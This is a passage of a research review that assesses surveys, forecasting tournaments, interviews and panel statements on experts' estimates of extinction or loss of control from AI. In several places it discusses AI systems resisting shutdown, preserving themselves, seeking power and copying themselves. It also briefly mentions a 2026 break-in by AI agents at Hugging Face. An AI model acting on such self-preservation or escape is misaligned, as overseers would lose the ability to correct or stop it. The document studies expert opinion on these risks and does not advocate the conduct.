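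The most convincing evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so committed campaigners on AI risk cannot be responsible for the result.

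The evidence that makes the sample look representative also makes the answers look less informed, though. The "very little" option included people who could not remember thinking about the subject at all. If they give the same median as everyone else, 5% may partly be a number that people choose for anything that seems unlikely but possible.

The survey's funding has also raised suspicions of bias, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for it, both support work on AI risk. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please funders, since such funding has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some. The organisers have published the questions and the anonymised answers, so readers do not have to rely on their word alone.

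### Objections to the questions

Other critics object to what the survey asks. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he criticised the survey for encouraging speculation about human extinction without specifying how it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already worry about existential risk.

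Dietterich's criticism has some basis, since one question required all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. But the three wordings about extinction didn't require this assumption, and they produced slightly higher estimates. AI Impacts also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned, even as an example.

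Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. Two of the three wordings name no cause beyond advances in AI, and the third mentions only a failure of control. One respondent may have imagined a machine that resists shutdown and another a terrorist with an engineered virus, and the survey adds their answers together. Other questions in the survey give a rough idea of which arguments researchers find plausible:

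- AI Impacts summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument from incomplete goals. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.
- Respondents judged 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only one whose median answer was below an even chance.
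- The median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. But the median estimate that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence was only 20%.
- Among 11 worrying scenarios, false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with wrongly set goals came seventh.

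Researchers thus seem to accept the argument from incomplete goals more readily than the argument from power-seeking. But these questions don't show whether the arguments account for the 5% estimate. To find out, a survey would have to ask for the probability of each step, as Carlsmith did for the six premises, and check whether the answers multiply to the respondent's overall estimate.

Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have no data behind them. Shendruk was responding to Anthropic's head of alignment science, who had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Even an insider has no past human extinctions from which to calculate a probability, so a precise number can make a guess sound like a measurement.

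AI Impacts largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that guesses are unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up is already relying on a guess about how dangerous it will be. Rough estimates from many informed people may be better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. This is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it does not show that the answers are accurate. Grace and colleagues note that specialists in many subjects have forecast poorly, and that respondents disagree so much that most of them cannot be close to the truth.

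### Surveys of other groups

Estimates vary far more between groups than between wordings of the Expert Survey.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting (2022) | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 524 authors from two machine-learning conferences (2019) | High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | 2% |
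| AI experts in the same study as the superforecasters (2022) | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 authors in the Expert Survey (2023) | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders (February 2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| The audience at a public event at Harvard | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

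The survey of AI safety leaders covered people attending a meeting on the subject, and the 59 are those who agreed to make their answers public. Their mean estimate was 34%. They also expected AI sooner, with a median date of 2033 for an even chance of systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and given them memos arguing for those ideas before polling them.

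People who work on a danger may know more about it than others, but they may also have chosen the work because they were already worried. A survey cannot separate these explanations for their answers. The safety leaders' answers help show what that community thinks, but would be misleading as a summary of opinion among AI researchers.

The Harvard result is an even clearer case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the Expert Survey's question and found a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began. The study gives several reasons why this differed from the 2023 result, including the self-selected audience, a change in wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers for answers, and more than two years of progress in AI.

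Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's replies. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual.

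The experts were estimating something much milder than extinction, though their figures sound far more alarming than a 5% chance of extinction with no time limit. Their examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. Their list of risks also included deliberate attacks and unemployment. When they assumed people would take practical precautions, the number of risks they put above 10% fell from 18 to five.

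Late in 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the 2023 Expert Survey, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress.

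The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2023 question covered all AI progress over the next five years and its most cautious answer was "much slower". Even so, opinion may well have shifted over those three years, as AI became much more capable and agents broke into real companies. How much weight the newer figure deserves also depends on how the organisers chose the researchers and how many replied.

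### Asking the models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the broad question from the 2023 Expert Survey, five times at every reasoning setting each model offered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The typical answer rose with the model's price, from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, but newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones.

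Although the 241 models agree, their answers are not independent. Models learn from much of the same text, including reports of the Expert Survey, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk also thinks the answers probably reflect how developers trained the models to respond.

The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers. That figure should not count as support for the argument either, because the models had to choose one of four causes, and the description of loss of control included flawed objectives, power-seeking and deception. The study's main practical lesson may be that someone who asks several chatbots about the risk will hear a consensus that does not exist among researchers.

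### What a median of 5% can support

The Expert Survey is good evidence that serious concern about extinction from AI extends beyond outsiders and a few campaigners. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Non-response could have inflated these shares, but probably not by so much that concern is actually rare among researchers.

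The survey is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Weather forecasters can improve with practice because they can check whether it rains on about one in 20 of the days they gave a 5% chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way. The respondents' dates for full automation also differed by decades depending on how the question was worded, so it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 5% and, say, 1%.

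The 5% also covers more than unintended catastrophe, because the broad question includes every way in which advances in AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, even deliberate attacks. The question about losing control is closer to unintended catastrophe, and about half of those who answered it put the chance at 10% or more. It does not specify which systems would escape control, or whether they would do so suddenly or over decades.

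The answers are also three years old. On Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, the median forecast for when AI will match people in general moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. It is hard to guess which way researchers' estimates of disaster have moved since the survey, if at all. Researchers who expect powerful AI sooner may think there is less time to make it safe, but between 2022 and 2023 the expected dates moved earlier while estimates of disaster fell slightly. AI Impacts recommends treating its figures as a reason for urgent and more careful analysis, not as numbers to act on directly.

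## Interviews, open questions and debates on why experts disagree

The surveys measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, but they don't explain why the answers differ so much. Other studies have used open questions, interviews and organised debates to find the reasons. In one eight-week debate, the two sides agreed that very powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust an argument with many steps.

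### What researchers name unprompted

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team asked AI researchers in 92 countries, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and got 4,260 usable responses, 3,718 of which answered this question. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 themes, assigning each answer to at most three.

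| Theme | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy; performance; regulation; alignment and control | 4.0% each |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality; models that nobody can explain | 3.8% each |
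| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk ranked 16th. Some related worries had their own themes, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these total at most 12%, since some answers may be counted more than once.

The misuse category includes incorrect as well as improper use, so it covers some harm that nobody intends. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes that few respondents specified who would misuse AI or how. Karanam answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not".

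The question doesn't support that conclusion, because people can take a danger seriously without naming it as their biggest worry. A researcher might be almost certain that fake videos will mislead voters, put the chance of extinction at 5%, and name misinformation as the biggest worry. UCL would record "misinformation" and AI Impacts would record "5%", and both would be right. In the Expert Survey, too, more respondents were seriously concerned about false information than about any other scenario, although the median estimate for extinction was 5%.

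O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could predict the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The objection is fair, but answers to an open question can't distinguish a researcher who dismisses extinction from one who gives it a 20% chance and worries more about something else.

The UCL team also interprets its results as showing that researchers see AI as normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Yet 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The doubters were five times as likely to name hype as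 their main worry. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting powerful AI does not by itself make researchers cautious.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Some researchers may be unconcerned because they have never come across the arguments. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI professionals to rate nine statements about AI. About two thirds were academics and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. Their opinions tended to fall into two groups.

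The first group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

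Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least one in five agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew nothing about it beyond the name. For scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the share was 58%. For instrumental convergence it was 63%, and only 21% knew that idea fairly well or well. (The study's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

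Respondents who knew the terms were somewhat more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the overall relationships were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was −0.30, so differences in familiarity account for about 9% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). For the statement that researchers should be concerned, the correlation was only 0.09, and familiarity accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

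Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. However, people who are already worried probably read more about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. A person's job would also produce it, since safety researchers have to know AI safety terms and many chose the work because they were worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and even a small group with very strong views can create a weak correlation.

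An experiment within the survey could have helped settle this. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people reached it, about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of familiarity.

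*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study by Nate Soares and Greg Kestin, found a larger shift among people who attended their event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short public talk and then discussed it with Kestin, a physicist, who raised counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 estimated the risk both before and after the event.

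| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the effect, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only six points, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

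The audience was self-selected, the study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they should give higher answers after the talk. Still, the pattern suggests that the arguments mostly affect people who are new to them. Newcomers may be learning something important, or they may not yet have heard the best counterarguments. Before the talk, the people who knew most about the subject gave about the same estimates as those who knew least, so the link Field found between familiarity and concern does not hold in every group.

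### Company and university researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews covered AI that automates AI research, a process that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the researchers called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

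The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster AI progress would make every other AI risk worse. In 17, researchers feared that regulators and the public would be unable to keep up. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but in 16 interviews researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, citing obstacles such as limits on computing power. Some people evidently rank the risk highly even though they doubt explosive growth.

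Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were at universities. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while university researchers more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes a whole field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise one in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating what a doctoral student does.

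Both sides had explanations for the split. Company researchers had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. They also discussed the subject regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. One student said that anyone who raises it at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants traced this attitude to decades of broken promises in AI and to a culture that rewards criticism. The more sceptical participants answered that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Believers may also be more likely to join the companies in the first place.

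Interviews alone cannot show which explanation matters most, but Anthropic rapidly handed research work over to AI in 2026, which supports the company researchers' view that automation is feasible. Concern inside the companies has also become more public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

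The figure of 20 out of 25 should not be generalized to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improving AI, related workshops and personal recommendations, so most had already thought about the subject. The UCL survey, which sampled much more widely, found no such split between universities and industry. As Karanam notes, about 3% named existential risk in both. But the survey counted any firm as industry, while the interviews compared universities with a few leading AI companies, so the culture the interviewees described may be specific to those companies.

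### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

If people disagree because they know different things, a long exchange of arguments should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tested this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. A post that Hadshar wrote with the institute describes the tournament's four stages. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what others would forecast.

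Experts and superforecasters did not reach agreement, although Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that this was the hope, given the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups differed more about AI than about any other danger, and few people changed their minds.

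The format may have been partly responsible. In comments on the announcement, participants recall teammates who mostly had anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and replies that could take more than a week. One participant wanted to set up calls to uncover the underlying assumptions. Commenters also point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were not typical of their fields either. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as a leading danger.

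People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Knowing about machine learning would not obviously make anyone more worried about nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may come from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

By September 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Three of the four AI questions were about tests of language models.

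| What AI achieved | Probability that experts gave it | Probability that superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
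| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts are not necessarily more likely to be right about extinction, because they expected fast change elsewhere too, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. For 2024, they predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change.

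The participants with the best short-term records also didn't share a view of long-term risk, and the correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of existential risk was close to zero. The results therefore weaken the main reason for preferring the superforecasters' estimate, their record of accuracy, but give little reason to prefer the experts'. A person can also underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that it won't cause extinction.

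### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and more discussion. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31.

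The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that even these small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups does not measure opinion in general, but its size makes the lack of movement more striking.

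Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would surpass human mental performance in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%.

The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

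These differences reflected two views of what normally happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The sceptics also had less faith in theoretical arguments with several steps, and believed the concerned group's forecast depended on a longer chain of assumptions than their own. One commenter defends the sceptics on the grounds that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The concerned group believed the sceptics' forecast depended on more assumptions, because they thought many things had to go right for humanity to survive.

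The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, usually expected by 2030, would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of this kind. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was only a partial demonstration, because OpenAI could still stop its agents. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap in estimates by only about 1.2 points.

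Even good evidence might not bring the groups together. Suppose both learn of something that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, each group should multiply its odds of catastrophe by ten. The sceptics' probability would rise from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 71%. The gap would grow from about 20 percentage points to 70, even though both groups had reasoned correctly from the same evidence. To move the sceptics to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe.

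### Forecasts that change with events

Since 2025 the institute has tracked opinion through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It set up the panel because, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little systematic work had been done on what these groups believe about AI and why.

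The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report of LEAP's early results after a critic pointed out an error, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. One question had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge events, but the institute had reported the answers as if they were direct forecasts.

Opinions shifted more in LEAP's surveys than in the debates. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked people to predict AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between them in nine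 months. The change may reflect AI's progress in that time, though the survey results cannot prove it.

The panel still expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Todd, a panel member who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. AI researchers outside the panel had been even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about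 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

If people disagree about catastrophe because they expect different rates of progress, such surprises should eventually make their risk estimates converge. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). LEAP also asked for estimates under two scenarios (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

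| AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By these figures, the risk estimates for 2100 of two experts certain of opposite scenarios would differ by a factor of five. At the end of the 2023 debate, the estimates of the concerned participants and the sceptics differed by a factor of more than 150. Different expectations about the pace of AI over the next few years can therefore explain only a small part of the most extreme disagreements.

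In their written reasons, LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. A smaller disaster may provide evidence on this question. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

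## Workshops, expert panels and public statements

Panel reports and open letters contain only what a group of people agreed to publish together, unlike surveys, which combine separate answers. In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public that people were unlikely to lose control of AI. In September 2026, staff at leading AI companies told the public that AI might kill everyone within about a decade. Expert concern has clearly grown, but these documents are a poor measure of how much, because organisers usually chose the participants and everyone who signed had to accept the wording.

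### Asilomar, 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on the long-term future of AI while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, nearly all AI researchers. Their tasks included responding to worries about loss of human control. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

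Horvitz and Selman report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the panel's members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". One group suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the members also thought it would be valuable to do more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, "to minimize unexpected outcomes".

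The report gives no probabilities and hardly explains the panel's scepticism. The closest it comes is a remark that AI scientists themselves found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell suggest another reason in a chapter of AAAI's *Future of AI Research* (2025). They write that after several rounds of over-promising, AI researchers had learned to avoid speculating about the future and left the subject to philosophers such as Bostrom. The panel's confidence may therefore have come as much from professional habit as from a close look at the arguments.

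### Puerto Rico, 2015

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a conference in Puerto Rico, Selman recalls that the 2009 panel saw "no high urgency for immediate action" and that the warnings had come from outside the field. But five years later, many AI researchers thought progress was speeding up dramatically. Selman attributed this mainly to machines beginning to see and hear, which let engineers apply decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. Machines gained these abilities through neural networks, which many researchers had given up on.

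The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names Horvitz, Selman, Russell and the three founders of DeepMind among the organisers. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both already concerned about the subject, supported the meeting. The organisers kept the press out and forbade participants to pass on anyone's remarks without permission. People probably spoke more freely as a result, but outsiders cannot tell who objected to what.

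The meeting led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 8,000 people signed it within about a year. The letter recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and its strongest sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither extinction nor loss of control, so Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who helped invent modern neural networks, could both sign it, although they now disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is.

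An accompanying paper is more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide the research into four kinds:

- *Verification* checks whether a system meets its formal requirements.
- *Validity* concerns whether those were the right requirements. A robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to pick up as much dirt as possible can keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.
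- *Security* protects a system from deliberate manipulation.
- *Control* concerns whether people can still fix a system that they built wrongly. The paper recommends work on *corrigible* systems, which would not resist being switched off or given a new purpose.

Russell and colleagues argued that few people could be confident that the probability of human-level AI was negligible, and that this was enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as a homeowner insures a house without expecting a fire. They did not claim that human-level AI was close, but they pointed out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

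The insurance argument is sound, but it justifies only modest spending, such as a few research grants. Halting AI development would cost far more, and justifying it would require a better estimate of the risk than "not negligible". The Rutherford example is also one-sided, since the history of AI includes many confident predictions of advances that didn't happen.

### Asilomar, 2017

Two years later the same institute brought researchers to Asilomar to agree on principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected existing opinions on how to manage AI, condensed them into a list and revised it after surveying the people they had invited. Small groups at the meeting rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several competing versions. Everyone then voted, and the organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90%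 supported. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious.

Under such a rule, slightly more than a tenth of the participants can remove any principle. The final list shows where opinions overlapped, but it would omit a proposal that 85% of participants strongly supported as well as one that nobody supported.

The rule also favours wording that people can interpret in different ways. Principle 21 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) requires efforts against catastrophic and existential risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact". People can sign this whether they expect the impact to be enormous or close to zero. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves itself, without defining "strict".

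Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, and two signatories responded to it differently. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to prepare for the most capable AI possible. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist, but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might be close. He called that idea a distraction from bigger and nearer problems, such as job losses. He also worried much more about a terrorist using AI to kill people than about an AI system deciding to do so itself.

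### Chinese and Western scientists

Most people at these meetings worked in North America or Europe. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the members include Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

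The statements have been more direct than the Asilomar principles. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that, at the first meeting, Bengio called on developers to show that their approach was safe before training a system, and Russell added that those who could not should not build it. In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. The Venice statement, quoted by Futurism, warned that losing control of advanced AI, or using it maliciously, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. The Shanghai meeting focused on misalignment.

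These statements are good evidence that concern about loss of control is not confined to the West, since Yao and Zhang hold senior positions in Chinese science. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese or Western researchers think in general, because the dialogues exist to reduce extreme risks and someone who considered those risks imaginary would have little reason to attend. The signatories also overlap. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton signed two of them.

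### The AAAI panel of 2025

AAAI held a second presidential panel between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose 24 experienced researchers and covered 17 topics with them. Seven members of the 2009 panel served again, including Horvitz and Selman, and at least nine members of the new panel had signed the 2015 letter. Because of this overlap, the two panels and the letter are not independent evidence of expert opinion.

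*Future of AI Research* treats malfunction mainly as a reliability problem. Its chapters on factual accuracy and evaluation discuss false answers, changes in behaviour after deployment and tests that do not reflect real use. Loss of control appears in the chapter on ethics and safety, where Conitzer and Russell describe the argument from incomplete goals and conclude that AI systems would very likely end up with objectives that differ from people's. They also call self-preservation and acquiring resources "logical necessities" for almost any objective, a stronger claim than Gallow's or Thorstad's analysis supports.

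Since Russell has argued for this view for years, the chapter is better evidence of what its two chairs believe than of what all 25 members believe. It records a disagreement between researchers who focus on harms AI already causes and those who focus on future harms. Conitzer and Russell think the division is misleading, because AI can already be unsafe and because building a system likely to wipe out humanity would also be unethical.

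AAAI added a questionnaire, which 475 people answered. About two thirds of them worked mainly at universities, about half were in North America, and a fifth were students. The Decoder and TechSpot reported the answers about AGI.

| View | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Misinformation is among the most pressing ethical challenges | 75% |
| Privacy is among the most pressing ethical challenges | 59% |
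| A lack of rigour in evaluating AI is holding back research | 75% |
| Researchers on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate better | 56% |
| Scaling up current methods is unlikely to produce AGI | 76% |
| Research on AGI should not halt until full safety mechanisms exist | 70% |
| AGI that private companies develop should be publicly owned | 82% |

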